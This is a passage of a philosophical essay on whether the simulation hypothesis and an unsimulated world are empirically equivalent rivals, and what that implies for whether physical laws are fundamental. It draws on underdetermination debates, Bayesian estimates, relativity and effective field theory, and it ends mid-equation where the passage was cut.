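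Consciousness might even be evidence on the other side. Barta (2024), in *Zombies in the Basement?*, argues that if experience might depend on a particular material, we should take seriously the possibility that the material is silicon. Only simulated people would then be conscious, and they would wrongly believe that they had carbon-based brains. Barta concludes that consciousness, by itself, is not evidence either way. Barta probably gives too much weight to a possibility that nobody has a positive reason to believe, but is right that the biological view rests on observations of brains that would be simulated if we were pure sims. Anyone who uses the biological view to rule out being a pure sim therefore has to assume that our neuroscience describes unsimulated brains.

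### Do equal predictions mean equal support?

Laudan and Leplin warn that empirically equivalent theories may stop being equivalent when background assumptions change. This warning does not apply to the hypothesis that we are in a *perfect* simulation, which stipulates that no observation would differ if we were not in one. Whatever physicists discover next, defenders of the hypothesis can say that the simulation contained that too. Tulodziecki describes a similar strategy, in which defenders of a failing theory adjust its background assumptions after each new result, so that a series of temporary equivalences becomes in effect a permanent one.

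Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with the same observable consequences may still have different amounts of support. *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin*, a set of seminar slides, gives their two examples. The theory of continental drift implies both that the climate of each region has changed over time and that old rocks are magnetised in directions that no longer match the Earth's field. Measurements of the rocks confirm the second claim. This supports the theory of drift, which in turn supports the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism. So evidence can support a hypothesis without being one of its consequences. A consequence may also give a hypothesis no support. If reading scripture induced puberty, then boys in Lynchburg, Virginia, who read it for years would reach puberty. They do, but this doesn't support the hypothesis, because boys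 who never read scripture reach puberty too.

Indirect support of this kind is harder to find for the claim that a law is fundamental. The climate claim gained support from a broader theory that implied it, but a fundamental law does not follow from any deeper law. The simulation hypothesis does have a possible source of indirect support, since Bostrom's argument appeals to the growth of computing power. The support would be indirect because a perfect simulation predicts this growth no better than its unsimulated counterpart does. If Laudan and Leplin are right about evidence, their point may help the simulation hypothesis more than the view they would presumably prefer.

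Probability theory makes clear what remains of premise 2. Let F be the hypothesis that our basic laws are fundamental, S the hypothesis that we are in a perfect simulation of a world with those laws, and E everything that physicists observe. Bayes's theorem gives

P(S | E) / P(F | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | F)] × [P(S) / P(F)].

If both hypotheses predict E equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, and the observations leave the ratio of the probabilities unchanged. In this form, premise 2 is a mathematical result. But it does not imply that the two hypotheses are equally probable, because they may not have been so before the observations. The indirect support that Laudan and Leplin describe belongs in the last factor, so the dispute is then about premise 3.

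One might still deny that people in the two worlds would have the same evidence. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that when we see a cube, our perception of the cube itself is part of our evidence, and that a simulation would contain no cube. On this view, someone who really sees a cube can know that there is no simulation. Chalmers replies that if you know that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms, you should be 90% confident that the one in front of you is a hologram, even if it is real. Likewise, if most people with experiences like ours are simulated, even someone who sees a real cube should not be confident that they are unsimulated.

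The reply depends on having some reason to think that simulated people are common, just as the visitor has a reason to suspect holograms. Chalmers acknowledges that the simulation argument is crucial here. The mere possibility of a perfect simulation is therefore not enough against someone who shares Peacocke's view of evidence.

André Kukla responded to Laudan and Leplin with methods for constructing a rival to any theory T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of them. One rival is the claim that everything observable happens as T predicts, but T is false. Another is that the world obeys T whenever someone observes it and follows different laws the rest of the time. These rivals can be constructed without a case-by-case search for a competing theory, but they don't explain why the observations fit T.

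A simulation can supply the missing explanation of why observations agree with T. Bostrom's simulators, who fill in microscopic details only when someone looks, would create a world that behaves as T predicts when observed and differently when unobserved. A program that computes every particle would explain the observations more directly, because it contains the equations of T. Simulation rivals are therefore better than most of Kukla's, but they can explain the observations without our having evidence that they are true.

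### Simplicity and other virtues

A natural objection to premise 3 is that an unsimulated world is simpler. The simulation hypothesis requires a program that contains our laws or something that generates them, and it adds a computer and a host world with its own laws. Yet it makes no additional predictions. It also doesn't explain why the host world has the laws it has, so the question of why there are these laws and not others arises again for the host world.

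Philosophers count simplicity among the theoretical virtues, along with explanatory power, fit with other theories and success in predicting new phenomena. Some hold that a theory with more of these virtues is more likely to be true. Critics such as van Fraassen regard the virtues as practical advantages. They argue that a simple theory is easier to use, but that this is no reason to expect the world to be simple.

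Tulodziecki argues that even if everyone agreed that the virtues indicate truth, they would not provide a general method for breaking ties. In serious scientific disputes, it is rare for one theory to have virtues and its rival to have none. Whether the virtues settle a particular dispute depends on how they contribute to it, for example by helping scientists answer their questions. Tulodziecki contrasts these disputes with conspiracy theories about faked moon landings. With enough effort, someone can make such a theory fit all the evidence, but that does not make it a serious rival.

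The perfect simulation hypothesis is in some ways closer to the conspiracy theory. It gets all its empirical success from ordinary physics, suggests no experiments, and fits any result. So it may be one of the unusual cases in which only one side has the virtues. But unlike a conspiracy theory, it does not require anyone to misread the evidence, and simplicity supports only a rather limited conclusion here. A physicist can accept a law without taking a position on whether it is fundamental. This neutral position is more probable than either F or S, because it is true if either of them is. Simplicity may be a reason not to add a host world to physics, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason to believe that there is no host world.

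### Kipping's calculation

An alternative is to give the hypotheses prior probabilities and update them on the evidence. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, Kipping (2020) merges the first two of Bostrom's three propositions into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants, and compares it with the hypothesis that somebody does. He assigns each a prior probability of 1/2. The only evidence is that we are thinking beings in some kind of reality, which both hypotheses predict with certainty, so their probabilities remain 1/2.

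If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly unsimulated. If somebody does, there are N simulated realities and one unsimulated reality, and our chance of being in the unsimulated one is 1/(N + 1). Averaging over the two hypotheses gives

P(unsimulated) = 1/2 + 1/[2(N + 1)].

The probability that we are simulated is 25% with one simulation and 45% with nine. As the number of simulations, N, grows, the probability approaches 50% but never reaches it. Kipping derives N from a family tree in which each reality that runs simulations runs the same number of them, and a fixed fraction of those simulations run their own. The details of the tree hardly affect the probability once N is large.

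The result also changes little if we consider that humans have not yet created any such simulations. If each reality that runs simulations runs ten, the probability that we are simulated becomes about 47%. But if humans began to run them, the hypothesis that nobody ever does would be false, and we would almost certainly be simulated.

Most of this follows from the choice of priors. If the prior probability that somebody runs simulations is q, the method gives a probability of qN/(N + 1) that we are simulated, which is close to q when N is large. Kipping set q to one half and got slightly less than one half. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* reports Bostrom's objection that one could just as well divide the probability equally among his three original propositions, giving each one third, or divide up the possibilities in some other way and get any result at all. Bostrom adds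 that Kipping's result does not conflict with the simulation argument, which supports only the disjunction. Kipping concedes that equal priors may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis because it is much more complex, which makes simplicity relevant again.

Kipping's method also gives a hypothesis no extra weight for containing more people. Thomas argues in *Simulation Expectation* that Bostrom's evidence supports a claim about the *expected* number of simulated people. Our descendants may be unlikely to simulate the twenty-first century, but they could do so an enormous number of times using few resources. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they run a million such simulations, each with as many people as the original. The expected number of simulated people is then 10,000 for each unsimulated one. By Kipping's method, the probability that we are simulated would be about 1%. If we instead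 weighted each hypothesis by the number of people like us that it contains, the probability would be about 99.99%. The probability can therefore depend more on how we should reason from our own existence than on any fact about computers.

Every law that a simulation produces is non-fundamental, so the probability that we are simulated sets an upper limit on the probability that our basic laws are fundamental. On Kipping's figures, the limit is just over 50%. Godfrey-Smith notes that Chalmers, in his book, gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of at least 25% or so, which puts the limit at about 75% or less. Godfrey-Smith gives a 10% probability that roughly humanlike experience is possible in a simulation, and a probability far below 1% that anyone would create the huge numbers of simulated people on which the argument depends. Together, these estimates put the probability that we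 are simulated below 0.1%, and the limit above 99.9%.

Premise 3 is false if any of these judgments is justified, because then something other than the predicted observations favours one hypothesis. But it would be hard to persuade someone who started from a different prior, and by premise 2 no observation of our physics would reduce the disagreement.

### Stanford's charge against artificial rivals

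Stanford's *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) charges that rivals like Kukla's only repeat Descartes's doubt. Stanford objects differently to rivals made by adding a claim to a particular theory, such as adding to Newton's theory the claim that the whole universe is drifting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton's theory implies that nobody could have evidence about the velocity of the universe as a whole. A sensible physicist can therefore drop any claim about that velocity and keep the rest of the theory. A physicist could likewise keep the laws and drop the claim that they are fundamental, meaning that nothing outside the world explains them. This deals with the rivalry while giving up little of physics, but it also accepts the argument's conclusion.

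Simulation rivals have two possible defences against the comparison with Descartes's demon. First, on Chalmers's view, tables and electrons exist in a perfect simulation, so the simulation hypothesis casts doubt on much less than the demon does. Second, Bostrom's argument gives some reason to believe in simulators, whereas nothing we know suggests that demons exist. Philip Kitcher has asked critics of scientific theories to produce a rival serious enough to threaten our confidence in those theories. The simulation hypothesis is at least a candidate, since people already run simple simulations and have scientific reasons to run better ones.

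The two defences support different kinds of simulation, so the rival with the best independent support is probably not the one that fits the equivalence argument. Bostrom's argument for simulators depends on simulations needing little computing power, and simulations that need little take shortcuts. If an observer could ever detect a shortcut, the simulation is not perfect and premise 1 does not apply to it. The simulators could preserve the equivalence by editing the memories of anyone who noticed an error, but then we would have to wonder whether our own memories were genuine, and we would again face much of Descartes's doubt. A simulation that computed everything in full detail would avoid both problems, but it would need far more computing power, so Bostrom's argument gives it much less support.

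Godfrey-Smith argues that anyone who suspects that hidden agents control the world should also suspect them of tampering with people's memories and background knowledge, including the knowledge on which the simulation argument relies. Chalmers replies that in a typical simulation most of our beliefs would be true and our reasoning would still be a good guide. Godfrey-Smith agrees that a person can suspect a simulation and still trust memory, but asks what reason there would be to trust it when the agents' motives are unknown. Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument if the simulation runs in full detail without interference, since ordinary causes would then form people's memories, but Godfrey-Smith seems to have the stronger one if the simulation depends on repairs.

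Birch (2013), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, finds a related weakness in the simulation argument's empirical support. Our evidence about what computers can do comes from our world, and if we are simulated it may be misleading. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers answers that if the evidence is badly misleading, a simulation is the most likely explanation, and if it isn't, the original argument applies, so either way we are probably simulated. Birch had already rejected the second half of this reasoning in an online discussion of the paper. He argued that assuming our evidence is accurate makes it much less likely that we are simulated, so we can no longer treat ourselves as equally likely to be any of the people, simulated or not, who have experiences like ours. Birch's point is strong if simulators usually invent the physics that simulated people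 see, and weak if they usually copy the physics of their own world.

Stanford also thinks science has an underdetermination problem that doesn't depend on artificial rivals. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, only to find later that a very different one fitted the same evidence. Physicists moved this way from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to today's. If the pattern continues, our present theories also have well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of yet. This history gives physicists a reason to doubt that a law is even internally basic. But new evidence can settle each such case in turn, so this history doesn't support the claim that observation could *never* show a law to be fundamental.

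### Space-times that no observer can tell apart

General relativity provides examples of permanent underdetermination that involve neither simulators nor demons. Light travels at a finite speed, so at any moment an observer can have received signals only from a limited region of space-time, the past light cone. Space could be infinite in one universe and repeat in another, where a traveller who went far enough in one direction would return to the starting point. If both universes expand fast enough, and the distance around the second is large enough, light never completes the circuit, so even an observer who lived forever would see the same things in both.

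David Malament studied such cases in the 1970s, and in 2009 John Manchak showed how to construct a twin for almost any space-time. The proof starts with a list of past light cones that together cover the original. For each cone, Manchak takes a complete copy of the space-time, leaves that cone intact, and joins the copy to the next one through cuts made outside the cone. The resulting chain of copies has a different overall structure but contains everything that any observer in the original could see. The method fails if some observer could see the entire space-time, because that would leave nowhere to cut. Assuming that local laws hold everywhere does not rule out the twin either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports, because the cuts and joins do not change the geometry around each remaining point.

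Stanford's comparison with Descartes's demon has little force against these examples. Nobody deceives the observers, the existence of their tables and electrons is not in doubt, and a theory that physicists already accept permits both space-times. The philosopher of physics John Earman suggests from such cases that only a lack of imagination keeps us from finding similar ones in other areas of science. Most philosophers are not persuaded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the convincing examples all come from one highly mathematical part of physics. One can also object to Manchak's twins on grounds of simplicity, since no cosmologist would propose a chain of cut and rejoined copies as a description of our universe. The infinite and repeating universes are harder to dismiss this way because neither is obviously contrived.

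These examples are better supported than the simulation case in that general relativity explains why the observers cannot tell the space-times apart, whereas the perfect simulation hypothesis simply assumes that observers can't tell whether their world is simulated. The missing information is also more familiar. The two universes differ in how regions of ordinary space-time fit together, while a simulated world and its unsimulated counterpart differ in whether there is another world with its own laws. Cosmologists can keep using general relativity without deciding what shape the whole universe has, and physicists could likewise keep using their basic laws without deciding whether those laws are fundamental. But physicists would then have to give up the claim that a final theory of our world would be a final theory of everything.

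## Whether the simulated and unsimulated worlds are two theories or one

The argument from empirical equivalence needs two rival hypotheses, one with a host world and one without. Some philosophers would reply that these are one theory in two wordings, so there is nothing to decide. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus 2010) gives simple cases in which such a reply is plainly right. A biochemistry textbook in French and its German translation make the same predictions, but nobody would say that the evidence leaves us with a hard choice between them. The same goes for a theory in metric units and its imperial version.

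### Norton's argument

The philosopher of physics John Norton thinks that many famous examples of empirically equivalent theories may be one theory in two wordings. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, starts from what it takes to prove that two theories have the same observable consequences. The proof has to describe those consequences, and usually the only practical way to do so is in the theory's own terms, such as "field" or "electron". A short proof therefore has to match the structure of one theory to the structure of the other. If the two structures convert into each other without loss, the theories are probably two wordings of one theory. If one theory has extra structure, the other yields all the same observations without it, so the extra structure probably represents nothing physical. Norton doesn't claim that this must be so, and anyone can still insist that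 the extra structure is real.

A perfect simulation is by definition observationally equivalent to an unsimulated world, so the proof of equivalence is very short. We can calculate what a telescope will show without referring to the host world, so on Norton's argument the host world looks superfluous.

Norton groups brains in vats with Kukla's artificial rivals and with the idea that the world began in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. These hypotheses rely on the structure of an ordinary theory to get their predictions and then deny that the structure is real, which Norton calls "gratuitous impoverishment". He thinks fossils are strong evidence for an ancient Earth and no evidence that it began in 4004 BC. Whether his complaint applies to the simulation hypothesis depends on whether simulated rocks and electrons are real. If they are, the hypothesis adds to physics without removing anything.

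Frost-Arnold and Magnus think that discarding an addition to a theory is a bigger step than Norton suggests. Suppose that one theory is standard particle physics and the other adds an undetectable dragon in the garage. If someone invented a dragon detector a century from now, it would turn out that the theories had been different all along. So we can treat the dragon as mere words, and the theories as identical, only if we have already decided that there is no dragon. Frost-Arnold and Magnus conclude that, outside trivial cases such as translation, calling two theories identical always depends on a decision about what exists, and that no rule settles when to make it.

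They say the reply is a mistake if later scientists will be able to detect the difference, and unwise if the extra posit helps scientists develop the theory. Before anyone had detected a neutrino, physicists had good reason to expect that better instruments would detect one, but no improvement to a microscope brings anyone closer to detecting absolute velocity.

Both considerations count against the host world of a perfect simulation, which is undetectable and gives physicists no guidance. They count less against the host world of an imperfect simulation, because a specific assumption about the implementation can suggest what to measure.

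### Quine's translation criterion

Quine proposed a more formal test, which Magnus (2003) examines in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*. Two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and reinterpreting the predicates of one makes it logically equivalent to the other. Suppose someone rewrites a physics textbook with the words "electron" and "proton" swapped. The new book appears to contradict the original because it puts "electrons" in the nucleus, but swapping the words back removes every disagreement.

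The simulation hypothesis seems to fail this test. A statement about the computer's memory could be translated into a statement about the particles that the memory represents. But the host world also contains a power supply, probably some programmers, and whatever else exists there, and the theory of an unsimulated world has nothing that corresponds to these. The exception would be a "host world" that consisted only of the computation. In that case, it is hard to say what distinguishes a simulated world from an unsimulated one that happens to be computational.

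Magnus doubts Quine's criterion, partly because it treats some theories as identical that philosophers have seriously debated as rivals. He also rejects simply deferring to scientists. In 1926 physicists came to regard Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Heisenberg's matrix mechanics as two forms of one theory. But Schrödinger's waves spread out, so his theory then implied that a small detector would register only part of an electron's charge, while Heisenberg's did not. The two became one theory only after further work. Magnus concludes that we can study underdetermination without a general criterion, by looking at particular rivals and asking whether anything important depends on the difference.

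### Absolute velocity

The simplest precedent is van Fraassen's example of a drifting Newtonian universe. Each constant velocity of the solar system's centre of gravity through absolute space gives a different version of the theory, and Newton thought the velocity was zero. The versions are empirically equivalent because Newton's laws relate forces to accelerations, which a constant drift does not change. A car that goes from 0 to 20 metres per second in 10 seconds accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. If the whole universe is drifting in the same direction at 1,000 metres per second, the car goes from 1,000 to 1,020, and its acceleration is the same.

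Acuña argues in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* that this tie is only a symptom of a superfluous quantity in the theory. Physicists can remove the quantity by using neo-Newtonian space-time, which has a definite time between any two events and a definite distance between any two simultaneous ones, but no fact about whether a place now is the *same* place as one a minute ago. Without such facts, absolute velocity means nothing, so the infinitely many rivals reduce to one theory. Acceleration still makes sense. To calculate the car's acceleration, we take the steadily moving frame in which it is at rest at the start and the one in which it is at rest at the end, and divide their relative velocity (20 metres per second) by the time (10 seconds).

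In a simulation, the counterpart of absolute space could be the coordinates in which the computer stores positions. A particle would be at rest in those coordinates if its stored position never changed, and a technician in the host world could read off how fast the simulated solar system was drifting. If the arithmetic were exact, adding the same velocity to everything would change the stored numbers without changing anything the inhabitants could measure. The inhabitants would therefore be right to drop absolute velocity from their physics, and would be wrong only if they also claimed that nothing anywhere corresponds to it.

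### Lorentz's ether frame

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz held that light travels through an ether, which is at rest in one particular frame of reference. On his theory, objects that move through the ether shrink in the direction of motion, and moving clocks slow down, by just enough to make the motion undetectable.

If a rod that is one light-second long at rest flies lengthwise through the ether at 60% of the speed of light, its length and the rate of its clock both fall to √(1 − 0.6²), or 80%, of their values at rest. The rod is then 0.8 light-seconds long. A flash from the back of the rod gains on a mirror at the front at 40% of the speed of light, so it takes 2 seconds to get there. On the return trip, the flash and the back of the rod approach each other at 160% of the speed of light, which takes 0.5 seconds. The round trip lasts 2.5 seconds, but the slowed clock shows 2 seconds,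 the same as it would if the rod were at rest.

Einstein's special relativity predicts the same readings without an ether. Einstein opened his 1905 paper with a magnet and a wire. In the physics of the time, moving the magnet past the wire creates an electric field, which drives a current. Moving the wire past the magnet creates no such field, and a different force drives the current, but an ammeter shows the same value in both cases. Einstein concluded that these are two descriptions of one situation. Frost-Arnold and Magnus contrast this with Galileo, who said that people below deck cannot tell whether their ship is moving but still thought there was a fact about whether it was.

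Lorentz never gave up the ether frame, and Norton grants that nothing compelled him to. Most physicists abandoned it because any other steadily moving frame would have served equally well. They came to regard the ether frame as a fiction rather than an unknowable truth.

A computer could supply something very much like Lorentz's frame. A straightforward program advances the whole simulated world one step at a time, so there is a global clock, and all the events that the computer works out in one step are simultaneous by that clock. Relativity gives the inhabitants no such universal "now". If the program reproduced relativistic laws exactly, no inhabitant could find out which distant events shared a step with their own. (A simulation doesn't have to work this way. A program could also compute different regions in different orders, and then its steps might not single out any frame.)

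The ether case also reveals a weakness in the claim that the rivals are identical. One of the two original theories won, whereas in the Newtonian case a new theory replaced all the old ones. A physicist who says that Lorentz's theory and Einstein's are the same means that Einstein's is right about what exists, and Lorentz would have disagreed. Likewise, someone who discards the host world and then declares the two hypotheses identical has in effect decided that we are not simulated. They may be right, but they have answered the question rather than shown that there was none. Their answer therefore needs support from simplicity or something else.

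Such a decision can also be premature. Frost-Arnold and Magnus point out that physicists would have to bring back absolute velocities, which Einstein removed, if they ever adopted Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics.

### Poincaré's heated disc

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined two-dimensional physicists living on a flat disc of radius R. The temperature at distance r from the centre is proportional to R² − r², so the disc is hottest at the centre and falls to absolute zero at the edge. The length of everything on the disc, including the physicists, is proportional to the local temperature, so things shrink as they move towards the edge. The physicists don't notice, because their rulers shrink with them.

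Suppose that R is 100 times the length of a ruler at the centre. Halfway to the edge, a ruler has 75% of its original length. By adding up the shrinking rulers, the physicists measure about 55 rulers from the centre to the halfway circle, where an outsider would count 50. They measure the circle itself as about 419 rulers. The ratio of circumference to radius is then about 7.6, but in flat space it is 2π, or about 6.3. They also find that they can never reach the edge. A point that an outsider places 99 rulers from the centre is about 265 rulers away by their measurements, and the measured distance grows without limit toward the edge. They conclude that they live on an infinite surface with the curved geometry that Nikolai Lobachevsky described. The behaviour of light seems to confirm this, since Poincaré also has light bend as that geometry would require.

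One of the physicists then suggests that the world is a finite flat disc on which rulers shrink. No measurement can decide between the two accounts, so Poincaré concluded that the choice of geometry is a convention, for us as well as for them. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, generalised the argument. Any geometry will fit the measurements if we add a "universal force" that distorts all objects equally. He compared choosing a geometry to choosing a unit of length, so for him the rival accounts were the same theory expressed in different languages.

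Acuña disagrees, arguing that even if the two theories are genuine rivals, the evidence doesn't support them equally, because physicists have reasons to believe in ordinary forces but none to believe in a universal force. Such a force has no known source and is undetectable by definition. Another difference between the theories bears on Quine's criterion. Quine claimed that a cosmology with infinite space translates into one with finite space and shrinking objects. Magnus replies that the finite cosmology has a centre, and the infinite one has no special point to match it. Poincaré's disc also has a special point, which is hotter than all the others.

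The flat disc and its temperature correspond to how the host computer lays out its data. A program might store the simulated world in a flat array and include a rule that makes distances near the border come out longer, so that the inhabitants would measure a curved space. In Poincaré's story, the rulers and the disc share a space and the narrator can see the rulers shrink, but nothing in the host world has to get shorter when a simulated ruler moves. The programmer can be right that the array is flat while the inhabitants are right that their space is curved. This assumes that the inhabitants live in a space, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

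### Simulation realism

Chalmers holds that the objects in a perfect simulation are real, a view he calls simulation realism. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), he defends it by breaking the simulation hypothesis into parts. Two of these are that computational processes underlie the particles of physics and that beings outside our space-time created the world. For people whose brains are outside the simulation, a third part is that their minds are outside physical space-time too. None of these implies that there are no tables. When scientists learned that water consists of molecules, they didn't conclude that there was no water, and on Chalmers's view an electron made of bits is still an electron. If we were in a simulation, we would have to give up a few beliefs, such as the belief that electrons are fundamental or that all of reality began with the Big Bang.

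In later work, Chalmers relies on the claim that physical theories are about structure. They describe how things behave and how they are related, but not what the things are in themselves. On this view, a photon is whatever plays the role of a photon, so if the states of a computer play that role, photons are real and the laws about them are true. He treats space in the same way, as whatever plays the role of space: things move through it continuously, they usually affect each other more when they are closer, and it causes our experiences of distance.

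The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties and that a simulation would have none. Chalmers replies that experience presents space as Euclidean and the same for all observers, and that some people are still six feet tall even though relativity has shown that our world contains no such space. Peacocke imagines a world of sounds that move in two dimensions of space and also up and down in pitch, and that affect only sounds of similar pitch. Pitch plays part of the role of a spatial dimension there but doesn't seem to be one. Chalmers answers that if pitch also caused our experiences of distance, we would say we had discovered that one of our three dimensions was made of pitch. He is less sure what to say if pitch didn't cause those experiences.

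In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) argue that Chalmers is only partly right. Some philosophers believe that the greenness of grass is a basic quality of the grass, over and above how it reflects light. If so, a digital simulation might lack that quality, in which case "grass is green" would be true there structurally but false qualitatively. This objection has some force for beliefs about colours and other minds, but much less for the laws of physics, whose equations describe how charges and masses behave and have no term for greenness.

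If Chalmers is right, our basic laws hold even in a simulation, though something may lie beneath them. His simulation realism also answers Norton's complaint about impoverishment, since the simulation hypothesis no longer implies that anything in physics is unreal. But it doesn't support the claim that the two hypotheses are one theory, because on this view the existence of a deeper computational level is a substantive claim, like the claim that water is made of molecules.

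### What a host world adds

Unlike an absolute velocity, which has no effects, a host computer, if there is one, produces everything that happens in our world. Norton's argument depends on whether physicists need a structure to derive their predictions, and they don't need the host world for that. But something can be unnecessary for prediction and still cause what we predict. For example, you can predict how the hands of a sealed clock will move without mentioning gears or a battery, but you would be wrong to conclude that the clock has no mechanism.

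The two hypotheses also differ on what could happen. If we are in a simulation, someone in the host world might be able to change the laws or switch the machine off. Actual interference would make the simulation imperfect, but somebody *could* have stopped even a simulation that runs undisturbed to the end, and nothing similar is true of its unsimulated counterpart.

Our own simulations make it hard to dismiss the difference between a simulated and an unsimulated world as verbal. Anyone who runs the Game of Life on a laptop can pause it or bring a dead cell to life. If some patterns on the grid were physicists who disagreed about whether a laptop was running their world, we would know which of them were right. As far as anyone knows, there is no comparable standpoint from which to observe an absolute velocity.

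The simulated and unsimulated worlds seem to be different hypotheses, and the reasons for leaving out the host world seem to be reasons to think it doesn't exist. A strict positivist could still reply that a claim the inhabitants can never test has no meaning for them. That rule is too broad, because it would also make an infinite universe and a repeating one the same universe, since the two can look the same to every observer inside them.

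### Digital and analogue descriptions

The philosopher Luciano Floridi would reject a different part of the problem, the question of whether space is really discrete. In *Against digital ontology* (2008), he leaves open whether a digital model could describe the physical universe adequately, but he considers it a bad question whether the universe is digital in itself. Following Kant, he argues that "digital" and "analogue" describe how an observer conceives of reality at a given level of abstraction, not properties that reality has regardless of the level.

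A wire in a computer chip can be described as either continuous or discrete. A circuit designer treats its voltage as continuous, a programmer treats it as carrying a 0 or a 1, and a physicist who counts electrons finds discrete charges. It isn't obvious that any of these descriptions tells us whether the wire is digital in itself.

If Floridi is right, physicists who discovered a smallest length should not ask whether space is ultimately grainy or smooth. Berto and Tagliabue (2014), in *The world is either digital or analogue*, reject his argument and defend the view in their title. They object, among other things, that the intuitions embedded in science don't support him. But even if Floridi is right, the question about the host world remains, because the level of description may determine whether the wire counts as digital but not whether the wire exists. Floridi also notes that being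 digital and being a computation are independent. A computational universe could be analogue, and the physicist John Wheeler's view that everything physical derives from yes-or-no questions did not commit him to a cosmic computer.

### Algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller goes further in *Algorithmic idealism* (2025), which proposes that the basic question of physics is what an observer should expect to experience next, not what the world is like. The theory has two postulates. The first is that everything there is to say about an observer at a given moment, including what to infer about their past and future, depends on their "self state", the complete pattern of information that the observer is at that moment. The second is that each possible next self state has an objective likelihood, equal to the one a universal method of induction would assign. In Müller's preliminary version,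 this method favours continuations that take little extra information to compute from the present state, so past regularities tend to continue. Observers therefore usually find that things happen as if they lived in an external world with simple laws, although the theory doesn't assume one.

On this view it makes no sense to ask whether you are in an unsimulated world or in a very accurate simulation of one, because you are your self state, and the same self state may occur in both. If a simulation runs without any outside influence, it is just as correct to say that its inhabitants live in their own world. It becomes useful to say that they live in a simulation only when information leaks in from the host world. Müller also denies that you should expect to be simulated if most people are, since the likelihood of what comes next doesn't depend on how many copies of your self state exist.

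In Müller's account, even the possibility of a shutdown does not distinguish a simulated world from an unsimulated one. Müller imagines that somebody shuts down the computer simulating a woman named Charlie. To the people watching the screen, Charlie is gone. But Müller argues that she continues to experience her world as before, because her self state still makes that likely. If someone instead places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house, the figure on the screen is astonished, while Charlie herself probably goes on living in a world without the rabbit.

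Algorithmic idealism is the most thorough way of making the two hypotheses one, but it adds a very strong assumption about what exists and what happens to people. Nobody in the host world could check what became of Charlie. Müller designed the theory to agree with ordinary physics in the laboratory, so ordinary experiments don't yet favour it, though he hopes that a better version will predict some features of quantum theory. In his preliminary version, observers can't forget anything, which he regards as a flaw. If the theory is correct, the laws of physics are regularities that emerge from the rule about self states, so they are not fundamental whether or not a computer is running our world.

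## Why large-scale observations reveal little about small-scale machinery

An imperfect simulation would differ from its unsimulated counterpart in some possible observation, so the two cannot be one theory in two wordings. But the difference might be much too small to measure, because physics at large scales usually depends very little on what happens at much smaller ones. Collins, Perez and Sudarsky, in *Lorentz Invariance Violation and its Role in Quantum Gravity Phenomenology*, give the example of a meteorologist, who can treat the air as a continuous fluid without knowing that it consists of molecules. Physicists in a world that ran on a fine enough grid could likewise be unaware of the grid.

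### Effective field theory

Physicists make this idea precise with effective field theories, which are accurate at low energies and represent the effects of unknown small-scale physics as a series of small corrections. To build one, they list the particles they can observe and the symmetries they expect the small-scale physics to have. They then write down every term those symmetries allow and estimate how large its effects would be.

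The estimate comes from counting units. If the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant both equal 1, every physical quantity has units of some power of energy, and each term in the theory must have units of energy to the fourth power. In a term of dimension 4, the fields and derivatives already have these units, so the coefficient is a plain number. A term of dimension 5 needs a coefficient with units of 1/energy, and a term of dimension 6 needs one with units of 1/energy². If the unknown physics has a characteristic energy Λ, these coefficients should be roughly 1/Λ and 1/Λ². In an experiment at energy E, the two terms have relative effects of about E/Λ and (E/Λ)².

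Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider have an energy of about 10⁴ GeV. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the mass energy of a proton.) From cosmic rays, Beane and colleagues derive a lower limit of about 10¹¹ GeV for the inverse spacing of a space-time grid. If Λ has this value, a first-order effect at the collider is about 10⁴/10¹¹, or 10⁻⁷, and a second-order effect is about 10⁻¹⁴. At one electronvolt, a typical energy in chemistry, these effects are about 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰.

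A suppressed effect can still be conspicuous if nothing else produces it. Physicists first described radioactive beta decay with a term of dimension 6, in which four particles meet at a point. The effect was weak, but the decay would not have happened without it, so physicists didn't have to detect it as a tiny deviation from a larger effect. According to Collins and colleagues, the theory could work only up to a few hundred GeV, and the form of the interaction gave physicists enough hints to construct the present theory, in which the particles exchange heavy W and Z bosons. The inhabitants of a simulation might find similar clues to its implementation if the implementation caused some process that their other laws forbade.

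Terms of dimension 4 or less give no such hints, because they form a self-contained theory that works without the rest, and they retain very little information about smaller scales. *A Problem of Scale* (Ruetsche, 2025) explains a result that Joseph Polchinski obtained in 1984 for the simplest kind of field. He used the renormalization group, a method for tracking how a theory's terms change as one averages over its finest details. Within limits, whatever theory one starts with at very high energy, the theory that reproduces its low-energy predictions is very close to a family with only three adjustable numbers. Two programs could therefore differ in many ways at small scales and still give their inhabitants almost the same physics, as long as those three numbers matched.

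### Grid artifacts and improvement

In 1983 the physicist Kurt Symanzik proposed that a theory on a grid behaves at long distances like a continuous theory with extra terms. In the notation of lattice physics,

S = ∫ d⁴x (L₀ + bL₁ + b²L₂ + …).

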